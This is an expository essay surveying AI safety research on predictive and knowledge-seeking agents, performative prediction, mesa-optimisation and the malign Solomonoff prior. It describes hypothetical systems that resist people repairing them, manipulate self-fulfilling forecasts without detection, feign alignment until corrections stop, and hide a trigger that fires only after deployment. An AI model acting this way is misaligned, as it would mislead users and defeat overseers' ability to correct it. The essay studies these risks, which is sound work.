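Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and can predict the real world only half the time. A technician may come at step 50 to disconnect the box, which would cause an expected 25 errors over the remaining 50 steps. Watching the door for four steps beforehand adds an expected 2 errors. If watching would allow the agent to stop the technician, it reduces the expected number of errors whenever the chance of a visit is above 2/25, or 8%.

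Garrabrant's agent removes surprising things from the world, but an agent with a delusion box only has to stop observing them. A world model that did only this would be useless but probably not very dangerous. The danger is that it would have reasons to stop anyone from restoring its observations. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent with a similar conflict might look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. A prediction-seeking agent would have the same options, and the people trying to repair it would be among the threats.

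The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because it has to remain intelligent to learn. But survival isn't enough, because an intact agent that sees only what it expects learns nothing. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeker doesn't become a survival agent and may be the best suited of their agents for building an artificial general intelligence.

### What a knowledge-seeker might do to find out

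That recommendation is based on the knowledge-seeker doing what its designers specified, but this could still be terrible for everyone else. If Manheim's self-driving car valued only knowledge, it would have a reason to hit pedestrians. In Manheim's other example, a medical AI that is very unsure what a treatment does could get a precise estimate by giving it again and again, but this could harm the patients. Doctors also need to know whether treatments work, but they weigh the value of another trial against the risk to the patient. A pure knowledge-seeker would consider that risk only if it threatened the system's own ability to learn.

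Exploration can also destroy the agent doing it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study reward-seeking agents whose performance, in any computable environment, eventually approaches the best possible from their current position. They prove that if the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because for a person or an autopilot it would mean losing many ordinary abilities.

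The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the agent tries some course of action *n* times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. The agent's evidence can never rule out a world that is identical to the real one until attempt *n* + 1 and gives maximal reward forever after it. If the agent were in that world and never made the attempt, its performance would stay below the best possible, which contradicts the guarantee. So the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. If one of these has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero with further attempts.

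One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. An agent with the guarantee would have to find out whether it could fly.

AIXI doesn't have the guarantee, so it can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a simplified version of AIXI has a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or never gives a reward. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it estimates only a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever give a reward. Another attempt then isn't worth the lost reward, so the agent may wrongly give up on the action and never find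 out.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to an agent that seeks only knowledge, but two of the reward-seekers that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore in bursts, during which they act like the knowledge-seeker of Orseau and colleagues. That knowledge-seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because there is nothing to learn in one. It can avoid only the traps it has some reason to suspect, and this caution doesn't protect anyone else, because a collision is not a trap for the car if the car can still drive and take measurements afterwards.

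Curiosity can also be a reason to seek power. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses a variant of AIXI with a built-in exploration bonus. The agent prefers a region where it has many possible actions over one where it has few, because the first offers more to discover. It seeks control partly in order to explore, whereas people usually explain power-seeking as a means to further reward.

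Cohen and colleagues propose a safer way to explore, in which a mentor, possibly a human, chooses the exploratory actions. The more the agent expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The mentor has to be trustworthy but doesn't have to recognise every danger, because some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a human would probably never try them. An epistemic subsystem could similarly report what it is unsure about and let someone else choose the experiments.

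### The dark room

Neuroscientists and philosophers have had a similar argument about the human mind. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act and perceive so as to keep their surprise low. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the creature's model of the world, and free energy is an upper bound on surprise. The obvious objection is that animals should then find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

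Friston replies that a dark room lowers H(*s*), the entropy of the sensations themselves, but the principle concerns H(*s* | *m*), the average surprise of the sensations for a creature with model *m*. Suppose a creature expects light 90% of the time. Each moment of darkness has a surprise of −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits, while each moment of light has only 0.15 bits, so the creature leaves the room. An animal with the opposite expectations would stay, and Friston points out that some animals do live in caves.

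The reply works only if the creature's expectation stays at 90%. If it gets used to the room, it will come to expect darkness, and its surprise will fall even if it doesn't move. Thornton worries that almost any behaviour could minimise surprise under some model. In one of his examples, camera robots at a football match see a pink blob. A robot that expects every patch of an image to have texture wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. Another robot understands football, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch, and flees. Clark and Friston answer that selection would favour robots with suitable models. This is reasonable, but it means that explaining an animal's behaviour depends largely on explaining how it came to have its model.

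*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) revived the objection. They argue that hunger wouldn't obviously drive an agent out of the room, because hunger is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's forecast of life in the room: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If thirst works by making people predict that they are drinking, they can correct the error by drinking, but dropping the prediction may well be easier. Sun and Firestone also doubt that we explain much by saying that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will.

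Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some predictions are optimistic by design. The body holds them so confidently that it acts to make them true. For example, it expects adequate blood sugar even during a famine. On this view, beliefs and desires are not essentially different, and a prediction's direction of fit is "a constant negotiation". Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, thinks the free-energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

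Seth, Millidge and colleagues offer a different reply in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that an agent must first learn about the world to minimise its surprise over the long run. The quantity they use, expected free energy, includes a reward for gaining information, which they say arises naturally from the mathematics. If so, an agent that minimises long-run surprise would partly seek knowledge. But *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), which Millidge also worked on, shows that another way of extending free energy into the future gives the information term the opposite sign, so an agent minimising that version would avoid gaining information. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that there are several versions and suggest that experiments could determine which best describes real behaviour.

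Friston's reply is less reassuring for AI predictors than for animals. Evolution gave animals the expectations that get them out of the dark room, and these work much like goals. Training a predictor for accuracy tends to remove any expectation that conflicts with the data. If such a predictor did start acting to reduce its own surprise, it might learn to expect the dark. Experiments that reward learned agents for low surprise can test how far this happens.

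### From an assumed goal to behaviour

Ring and Orseau write the goal directly into their agents, so no training process has to find or preserve it. Their work therefore can't resolve Garrabrant's doubt about whether a system would ever come to have such a goal. But it does undermine the idea that a goal of accuracy would be harmless even in a very capable agent.

No computer could run these agents, because they consider every possible program. Ring and Orseau argue that they are still useful for studying the limits of computable agents, since only an incomputable agent can be sure of finding the best strategy. Leike and Hutter prove that an ordinary program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker. The program's choices eventually settle on the right ones, but nobody can tell when it has run for long enough. A real predictor might never discover that it could control its inputs.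 But doing so can be as simple as covering a camera, so this particular result may not depend heavily on ideal reasoning.

Some of these results are more firmly established than others. Ring and Orseau present theirs as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and their comparisons with the survival agent rely on specially chosen simpletons. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proves that the knowledge-seeker eventually behaves optimally for certain horizons, and the results about dangerous exploration are also theorems. The prediction-seeker, which is the closest of these agents to an AI system's world model, has the weakest formal support.

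The agent is also not fully part of its world, even in the version where the environment can rewrite its code, because an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs that code. The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world would be to have it predict its own actions along with its observations. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers usually assume that this fails, but nobody had proved it.

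Unlike most world models, the prediction-seeker can also act directly on its surroundings, and nobody reads its forecasts. A subsystem like Garrabrant's can affect its surroundings only through its forecasts.

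## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast that people read can change events even if the system that produced it has no goal. In the summer of 2014, one forecast projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened. Nuño Sempere's *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (2020) reports that this figure proved far too high, partly because it helped to trigger an international response. A commenter on Sempere's post gives an example of the opposite effect. Stock option prices were erratic before the Black–Scholes pricing formula was published, but soon afterwards they converged on the prices it gave.

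*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "performative" to machine learning for predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. In the paper's example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction is a fixed point if it is correct once its own influence is counted.

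### A forecast of a petrol shortage

Suppose a website publishes a forecast every Friday of the chance *p* that a town's petrol stations will run dry over the weekend. Drivers who see a high figure fill their tanks early, so the true chance rises with the forecast:

f(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

The true chance is 20% if the website publishes 0 and 80% if it publishes 1. A correct forecast *p* has to satisfy *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and the only solution is 0.5.

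The website's score is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the stations run dry and 0 if they don't. The expected error is

f(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − f(*p*))*p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*²

This error is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, plus f(*p*)(1 − f(*p*)), the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true chance.

| Forecast | True chance | Error from the gap | Error from uncertainty | Total error |
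|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only correct forecast has the highest error because it makes the weekend as uncertain as possible. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both wrong by 20 percentage points, but they have lower error because they make the outcome more predictable. They also get the same score, although a forecast of 0 leads to a shortage on one weekend in five and a forecast of 1 leads to a shortage on four in five.

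### Two ways to learn from the same score

Suppose the website publishes a forecast for a while, counts how often the stations run dry, and publishes that frequency as its next forecast. Starting from 0.9, the forecasts would be 0.9, 0.74, 0.644, 0.586 and so on, and their distance from 0.5 would shrink by 40% each time. The forecasts settle at 0.5 even though the website has no representation of drivers or of its own influence. If the chance of a shortage would have been 20% with no forecast, the website has more than doubled it. The website meets only one of the five conditions for Garrabrant's takeover, which is influence on what is scored.

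A learner that accounts for its own influence moves its forecast the other way. At a forecast of 0.6, the true chance is 0.56. If the learner treats 0.56 as fixed, it can reduce its error by lowering the forecast. If it also accounts for the change in f(*p*), it can reduce its total error by raising the forecast, and it keeps doing so until the forecast reaches 1. Starting from 0.4, it would lower the forecast to 0.

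Programmers who train a neural network by gradient descent can choose between these behaviours with a stop-gradient. This rule treats a quantity as fixed, so training can't improve the score by changing it. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes works as if it had a stop-gradient on the world, because the records don't show how an outcome would have differed under another forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use would leave it unchanged. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data resulting from that other model's use. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. For squared error in the petrol example, the response is weak enough if the slope of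 f is below 1, and the slope is 0.6.

Without these assumptions, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that could describe a road. If the forecast puts the chance of a jam below one half, drivers choose the road and it jams. Otherwise, it stays clear. No forecast is correct, and retraining alternates forever between forecasting a jam with probability 1 and with probability 0.

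They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together if predictions have only a weak influence on what they predict. In the petrol example, their formula gives an upper limit of 1.2 on the distance, which is no restriction on numbers between 0 and 1. If the slope were 0.05 instead of 0.6, the limit would be 0.1.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that directly minimise the error measured after the predictions have influenced the outcome. This makes sense for a lender that wants to lose less money. On the petrol website, it would produce a forecaster that always predicts 0 or always predicts 1.

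### More than one correct forecast

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true chance is

f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct if the newspaper published them. The 60% forecast is unstable, because retraining moves any nearby forecast further away from it. Retraining eventually takes a starting forecast of 55% down to 10%, and one of 65% up to 90%. Most of the newspaper's readers would care a great deal which of these happened, but the expected squared error is 0.09 in both cases.

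Instead of picking between them at random, a forecaster that accounted for its own influence would announce that a run is certain, which is worse. That forecast gives it the lowest possible error, 0.054. The true chance of a run would then be 94.6%, mostly because of the forecast.

The same difficulty arises with opinion polls. Sempere quotes an older analysis showing that a pollster who allows for voters' reactions can always find at least one prediction that will come true without changing who wins. Other predictions may also come true but change the winner.

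Checking forecasts against outcomes would not reveal any of this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data but whose predictions are still computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which roughly means that no efficient test can tell the two apart. If the newspaper's forecaster predicted 90% every week, an auditor there would find it perfectly calibrated.

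### Can a better score make forecasts honest?

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the highest score on average by reporting its true beliefs. Squared error (with the sign reversed) is one such rule. Another is the logarithmic score, which appears in Hudson's adviser example and is also used to train language models. But honest reporting is guaranteed to score best only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. In the petrol example, the logarithmic score makes it too risky to report 0 or 1, since a wrong answer would receive an infinite penalty. The forecaster scores best on average by reporting about 16% or 84%, although the true chances are then about 30% and 70% respectively.

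Oesterheld and colleagues examine other proper scoring rules, using fixed points as their standard of honesty. They prove that under every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the best report is not a fixed point, even where there is only one fixed point and the world dampens the forecast's influence. If f is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth range of functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0.

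Weak influence makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them. With squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best report and the true chance is at most the slope of f times the report's distance from 0.5. Suppose drivers respond half as strongly, so that f(*p*) = 0.21 + 0.3*p*. The honest forecast is 30%, but the best report is 15%, which makes the true chance 25.5%. The gap is 10.5 points, equal to the limit of 0.3 × 0.35.

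With only two possible outcomes, some scoring rules can bring the gap as close to zero as one likes by making the stakes grow exponentially with the probability reported. In the original petrol example, the best report under one such rule is 52.5%, when the true chance is 51.5%. But that rule penalizes an error near two-thirds about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect. They doubt that such rules are practical, because a model trained with one might be much worse at judging probabilities near one-half.

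With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every f of a given strength. To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes, in which the true probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. The best report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point. The simulation used toy worlds and a forecaster that knows f perfectly, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a real forecaster could gain.

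Competition between predictors may work better than a cleverer scoring rule. Hudson proposes scoring several predictors against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss. Suppose two forecasters serve the petrol website, drivers see the average of their forecasts, and each forecaster's score is the other's squared error minus its own. If one says 100% and the other says 50%, drivers see 75% and the true chance is 65%. The expected squared errors are 0.35 and 0.25, so the honest forecaster, who said 50%, wins. Each forecaster's best report is 50% whatever the other does, because making the weekend more predictable helps both equally and so gives neither an advantage.

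Hudson is mainly concerned that an adviser may give false estimates for actions that nobody will take. Earlier researchers found other remedies. The decision-maker can, at least occasionally, choose at random among all the actions, so that any estimate might be tested. Or the adviser can choose the action itself and be rewarded in proportion to how well things turn out, but this removes the separation between forecasting and acting that made a predictor seem safe.

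Another approach is to have the predictor forecast a world it can't influence. The website could score its forecaster only on weekends when it publishes no forecast. The forecaster would then predict 20%, which would be correct for those weekends. Publishing that prediction would make it wrong, because drivers who saw it would raise the chance to 32%.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski turned these problems into a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a forecasting system ostensibly built to maximise accuracy. One character worries that "if it says stocks will rise, they'll rise", and that many people will vote according to its predictions. Another worry is that the system will push the world towards whatever is easiest to forecast, because "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome".

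The story also considers prediction markets, where people bet on events. These create the opposite incentive, because a trader who can change an outcome should bet on something unlikely and then make it happen. In 2017, an unknown polling firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. Shares in her re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. According to a political scientist whom Sempere quotes, the people behind the poll probably wanted mainly to fool the press, but also to move the betting market.

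In the story's final problem, which is about goals that training might select, a part of the system thinks strategically and survives because it is useful. The other problems arise from how a forecaster scores its forecasts and how people respond to them. A forecaster could produce the self-fulfilling prophecies without any strategy.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, Maxwell (2019) responded by imagining a system whose world model may include something called the Predict-O-Matic, but which does not identify it as itself. Such a system would lack the awareness that Garrabrant's takeover requires. It could still make self-fulfilling prophecies, as the retrained petrol website does. If it counted shortages often enough, it would arrive at 50% while treating its own forecasts like any other fact about Fridays.

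### Why ordinary learning adjusts only the map

*Partial Agency* asks why optimising for accuracy usually changes a system's predictions but not the world they describe. In the discussion, a commenter suggested that learning algorithms assume each piece of data is independent of the rest, so they can't represent one prediction's effect on the next. Demski replied that this can't be the whole explanation, because Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing up programs as AIXI does, makes no such assumption and still doesn't systematically learn to manipulate the world.

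Demski's explanation is competition between hypotheses. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis has most of the weight in a petrol forecaster and always predicts 0, to keep shortages rare. The published forecast is then close to 0, while the true chance of a shortage is close to 20%. A rival hypothesis that predicts 20% has an error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the manipulator. The rival benefits from the predictable weekend without making a false forecast, so it gains weight. This raises the published forecast, which raises the true chance, and hypotheses that predict higher figures start to win. If there are enough hypotheses, the forecast ends up near 50%.

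This happens because each hypothesis is weighted by how well it would have predicted what happened, regardless of how much it influenced the published forecast. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, credits the action the system actually took. Demski sees a similar pattern in evolution, which favours genes that do better than their rivals even if the population as a whole does worse.

### FixDT: choosing among correct beliefs

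When several forecasts would each be correct if made, an agent could choose between them by their consequences. Demski's *FixDT* (2023) makes this a general decision theory. The agent knows how the world would respond to each belief it might hold. It may only adopt fixed points, which are beliefs that would be correct if it held them. Demski calls this the epistemic constraint. Among the beliefs that meet it, the agent adopts the one with the best consequences. His example is the railway platform in *Harry Potter* that people can reach only if they believe they can walk through the wall. Either belief would be correct if held, so a traveller who needs to catch a train should believe they can walk through.

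Ordinary actions fit the same scheme. If an agent's arm goes up whenever the agent believes it will, the agent chooses to raise the arm by choosing which self-fulfilling belief to have. Under this theory, some beliefs are therefore decisions, but false beliefs are still not permitted.

It is harder to say how an agent would learn which fixed points exist. It can't just try out a new one, because adopting a belief that it doesn't yet think would come true would break the epistemic constraint. In the comments, Sylvester Kollin also noted that a fixed point may exist even if the agent would never reach it by deliberating. The 60% forecast in the bank example is one such point, since repeated correction leads away from it.

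FixDT suggests a way for a predictor to pursue a goal of its own without making a false forecast. If the bank forecaster preferred a bank run, it could publish 90%, and its record would be as good as if it had published 10%. Garrabrant's subsystem had to distort its map to gain influence, so its readers had a chance to notice the distortion. A predictor that only chose among fixed points would leave no such evidence.

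### Are forecasts decisions?

Demski and Byrnes discussed this problem in the comments on one of Demski's posts about how people should be able to correct AI systems. Much of the exchange appears in *All of abramdemski's Comments + Replies*. Demski regards beliefs as a type of decision, because they affect the world whenever something in the world observes them. He thinks nobody has a good notion of a "purely epistemic" system. Byrnes suggested that the term could mean a system whose updates depend only on whether things are true or false, not on whether they are good or bad.

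Byrnes accepts that such updates don't determine which fixed point, or self-fulfilling prediction, a system reaches. If a system expects to stand up and then does, its expectation was correct and there is nothing to update. The same is true if it expects to stay seated and does. The accuracy loss is "applying no force either way" between the two. Byrnes also rejects the idea that the loss favours fixed points that make the world easier to predict, arguing that such a learning algorithm doesn't behave that way. Using some further rule to pick a fixed point therefore means choosing preferences, and doesn't interfere with the system's beliefs.

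Demski raised a separate question when he objected that updating on truth alone can't rule out a hypothesis that is itself an agent. He was willing to define a purely epistemic system as one in which no part optimises for anything but accuracy, and that optimisation ignores the effects of the system's own predictions. But he didn't endorse building one, because if people widely trusted it, ignoring its effects could lead it to make a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. He would rather have a system that tells its users when several different forecasts would each come true if it made them, leaves important choices to people, and takes some responsibility for the other choices.

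Both think some mechanism, rather than chance, should pick the fixed point. The Scientist AI design, for example, includes a rule for this. The two disagree about what happens without such a mechanism, and the answer depends on how the predictor learns.

The results of repeated retraining on observed outcomes support Byrnes's view. The petrol website settles at 50%, its least predictable state, and the bank forecaster goes to 10% or 90% depending on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same conclusion for gradient descent that treats outcomes as given, and note that which fixed point it reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point. They also show that a prediction market ends up near a fixed point if each trader has little weight.

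"No force" is still a little too strong. Retraining moves away from unstable fixed points, whatever their accuracy. Chance can matter too. In Byrnes's example, suppose the system stands up with whatever probability it predicts, then moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards what happened. The prediction doesn't move on average, but individual outcomes keep shifting it until it is close to 0 or 1, where the system almost always does what it predicts. The system becomes predictable although nothing rewarded it for that. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly warns that some methods for reaching stable models may implicitly favour less variable data.

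Training that credits a forecast with everything that followed from it supports Demski's view. The algorithms that Miller and colleagues developed do this explicitly, and ordinary reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward would do it too. Even a guarantee of "no regret", which means roughly that the learner does about as well in the long run as the best fixed alternative, can lead to either accurate or performatively optimal forecasts. The forecasts are accurate if the alternatives are scored on the outcomes that actually happened, as in the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, and performatively optimal if they are scored on the outcomes they would have caused, as in another setting that Oesterheld and colleagues cite.

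Selection between whole systems has the same ambiguity. If a company tests two forecasters on the same weekends in the same town, the honest one wins, as in Hudson's scheme. But if the company gives each forecaster its own town and keeps the one with the lower error, a forecaster that always predicts 0 beats an honest one, with an error 0.20 to 0.25 lower, without searching for anything.

For a forecaster that starts near the honest answer, the incentive to manipulate may be too weak to notice. Moving from 50% to 40% in the petrol example lowers the expected error by only 0.002, and the website would need about 2,500 weekends at 40% before the typical sampling error fell to 0.002. A forecaster that made thousands of similar predictions a day could gather the same evidence within hours.

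## Whether training for accuracy can select a predictor with its own goal

Training selects a predictor only for the accuracy of its forecasts, so it could produce one that forecasts well because doing so serves a goal nobody gave it. Hubinger and colleagues explained in 2019 how this might happen. They expected it mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, so they offered arguments instead of examples. Researchers have since reported finding optimisers inside real networks.

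### When training favours a model that searches

Training can produce a model that applies rules of thumb tuned in advance, or one that works out each answer afresh. A few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so searching through possible moves would not help. In chess and Go, almost every position is new, and the strongest programs search ahead from the current position.

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple formula for this trade-off. They measure search in bits, each of which halves the number of options left. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* kinds of situation, and each kind needs a completely different response. A model that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits to find. Training has to share the remaining bits among all the situations, but the model can apply its own *x* bits in full to whichever one it meets. Each situation therefore gets

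(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². The best amount of searching then depends heavily on how varied the world is.

| Kinds of situation | Best *x* | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search adds 1% to the total in the least varied world and doubles it in the most varied. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For a predictor, the most doubtful assumption may be that situations have nothing in common. Grammar and physics apply almost everywhere, so predicting two very different texts may require much the same methods.

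Favouring simple models can also favour search. A routine for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn through a long maze. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a routine that solves any maze, even if only one maze is ever used. Predicting people may have a similar effect, because people make plans, and a model that can work out those plans has most of what it needs to make its own.

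Other features of training make a learned search less likely. A penalty on running time favours rules fixed during training over a search carried out each time the model runs. Most training also changes the model in small steps, each of which has to improve it or at least not make it much worse, and a partly formed search routine may be no use. If engineers build a search into the system themselves, learning another one improves its performance less.

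By these standards, the warehouse robot's world model is unlikely to become an optimiser, because it models only one building and the planner already does the searching. A language model learns from text on every subject, much of it written by people pursuing plans, so most of the same considerations suggest that it would learn to search. But search is only one of the five conditions for a takeover. A predictor might search for the best explanation of its data without having any goal about the effects of its forecasts.

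### Why the goal need only accompany accuracy

Suppose pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can light it. A model that values pressing the button and one that values the light will both press as often as they can, so training that rewards light will reward both equally. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, a cleaning robot values dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant instead.

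Substitute goals like these can be easier to pursue than the base objective. In evolution, for example, a child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later, which is much slower than disliking pain. A substitute may also be easier for training to reach, because the model doesn't need to understand how the substitute relates to the base objective. There are also many more possible substitutes than correct goals. These points support Garrabrant's expectation that a system would end up pursuing an arbitrary goal.

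*Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that predictors are a partial exception. Training compares every forecast with the truth, so an agent that wants something other than good predictions must either lose some accuracy or predict well as a means to its goal. A language model that aimed to produce grammatical sentences would do well early in training, but it would mispredict every text that contained mistakes, and further training should correct this. Two kinds of goal could survive. The first never conflicts with accuracy on the training data. An example is making forecasts and outcomes agree by any available means, which requires better forecasts when the outcomes are old records. The second is some other goal that accurate forecasting happens to serve.

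Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind deceptive alignment. In their example, trainers want an agent to go to corner A of a grid, while the agent wants to go to corner B. It will make five trips, and the trainers will correct its goal if it goes to B on either of the first two. The agent gets to B three times if it goes to A on the first two trips and B on the rest, but only once if it goes to B on the first trip and is then corrected.

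This strategy requires a goal that extends past the next correction, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the corrections will stop. Predictive training does little to encourage the first two, because it scores each forecast separately and a model can predict most text without knowing anything about its own situation. But some knowledge of its situation would improve its predictions, for instance by helping it guess which texts its makers had collected. A model that forecasts the share prices of technology companies might read about AI for that purpose and learn about its own situation as a result.

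### Two world models with the same training error

Suppose engineers train the warehouse's world model on 10,000 hourly records from before the planner existed. Each record includes the state of the aisles and a field for whether a planner is connected, which is always "no". One possible model always outputs its best estimates. Another makes the same estimates and outputs them until a planner is connected, then outputs whatever will send the robot to the dimmest aisle.

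The two models give identical forecasts on all 10,000 records, so their errors are identical too. The part of the second model that would misbehave never affects its output on those records. Small changes to it don't change the error, so training on the records gives no reason to alter that part. A preference for simplicity might favour the honest model, which doesn't need the additional rule.

The engineers then connect the planner. A lit aisle would yield 12 parcels and a dim one 4. The honest model reports 12 and 4, and the robot collects 12. The other model reports 3 and 4, so the robot goes to the dim aisle and collects 4, as forecast. That is eight fewer parcels than it could have collected, but as with the crowded aisle earlier, the false estimate goes unnoticed unless somebody sends the robot to the lit aisle.

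The engineers could also have tested the model with the entry changed to "yes". This works if they think of it and the model has no other way of recognising a test. Random testing is less reliable. If the misbehaviour depends on something that occurs in one hour out of 100,000, testing on 10,000 randomly chosen hours will miss it about 90% of the time.

### What testing can't rule out

Demski and Garrabrant consider an extreme form of the problem, in which a program should only ever print 1 and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The tester can run the program but can't understand its code. Let BB(*L*) be the longest time that any program of length *L* that eventually prints a 0 runs before doing so. To be completely sure that an arbitrary program of length *L* will never print a 0, the tester has to run it for at least BB(*L*).

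BB(*L*) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Anyone who could calculate an upper limit for it could find out whether a given program would ever print a 0 by running the program up to that limit. Alan Turing showed that no general method can answer such questions, so no schedule the tester could compute would be long enough for every program.

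Demski and Garrabrant extend this to the average case. Even if every program except the slowest were easy to check, the average wait would be BB(*L*) divided by the number of programs. The number of programs grows only exponentially, so the average still grows faster than any computable function. Allowing only programs that compute quickly doesn't help much, because a slightly longer program can go far longer before it prints a 0.

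However, an average can be far from the typical case. Suppose that out of 1,000 programs, 999 print a 0 immediately and one waits a billion steps. The average wait is about a million steps, but a single step of testing exposes 99.9% of the programs. Designers want to know how likely a model is to fail after it has passed its tests. That depends on how often training produces models that fail late, which the Busy Beaver function doesn't measure.

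Training also doesn't pick programs at random. The argument doesn't strictly apply to a network with a fixed size and a fixed number of inputs, because such a network has only finitely many cases to test. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are about 10³⁰ cases, which is too many to test, but engineers can use other evidence, such as what happens inside the network.

Demski and Garrabrant give a better reason to distrust ordinary test results. A low average error is reassuring when mistakes fall at random, but an agent waiting for an opportunity would make its one mistake where it would do the most damage. The tester can't tell it which cases matter most without also telling it when to misbehave. The safety argument for the Scientist AI design is meant to put an upper limit on the probability that training produces such a predictor.

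### Agents inside a universal predictor

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that even an ideal predictor might contain agents of this sort. His argument concerns Solomonoff induction, which weights programs as AIXI does. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, however slowly it runs, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have a high weight.

Mark Xu develops the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Some simulated universes would contain intelligent beings. They might work out that a predictor elsewhere was giving weight to the program they lived in, and that they could affect the predictor's forecasts by controlling the part of their universe that the program prints out. They would make the output match the predictor's data until they gained influence. When the forecasts informed an important decision, they would change the output to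 get the result they wanted.

Xu estimates that a suitable universe might have a very short description. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading the output might take about 16 bytes, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By comparison, the data the predictor had seen before an important decision would contain perhaps a million bytes of information. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, because nobody has found one that produces intelligent life.

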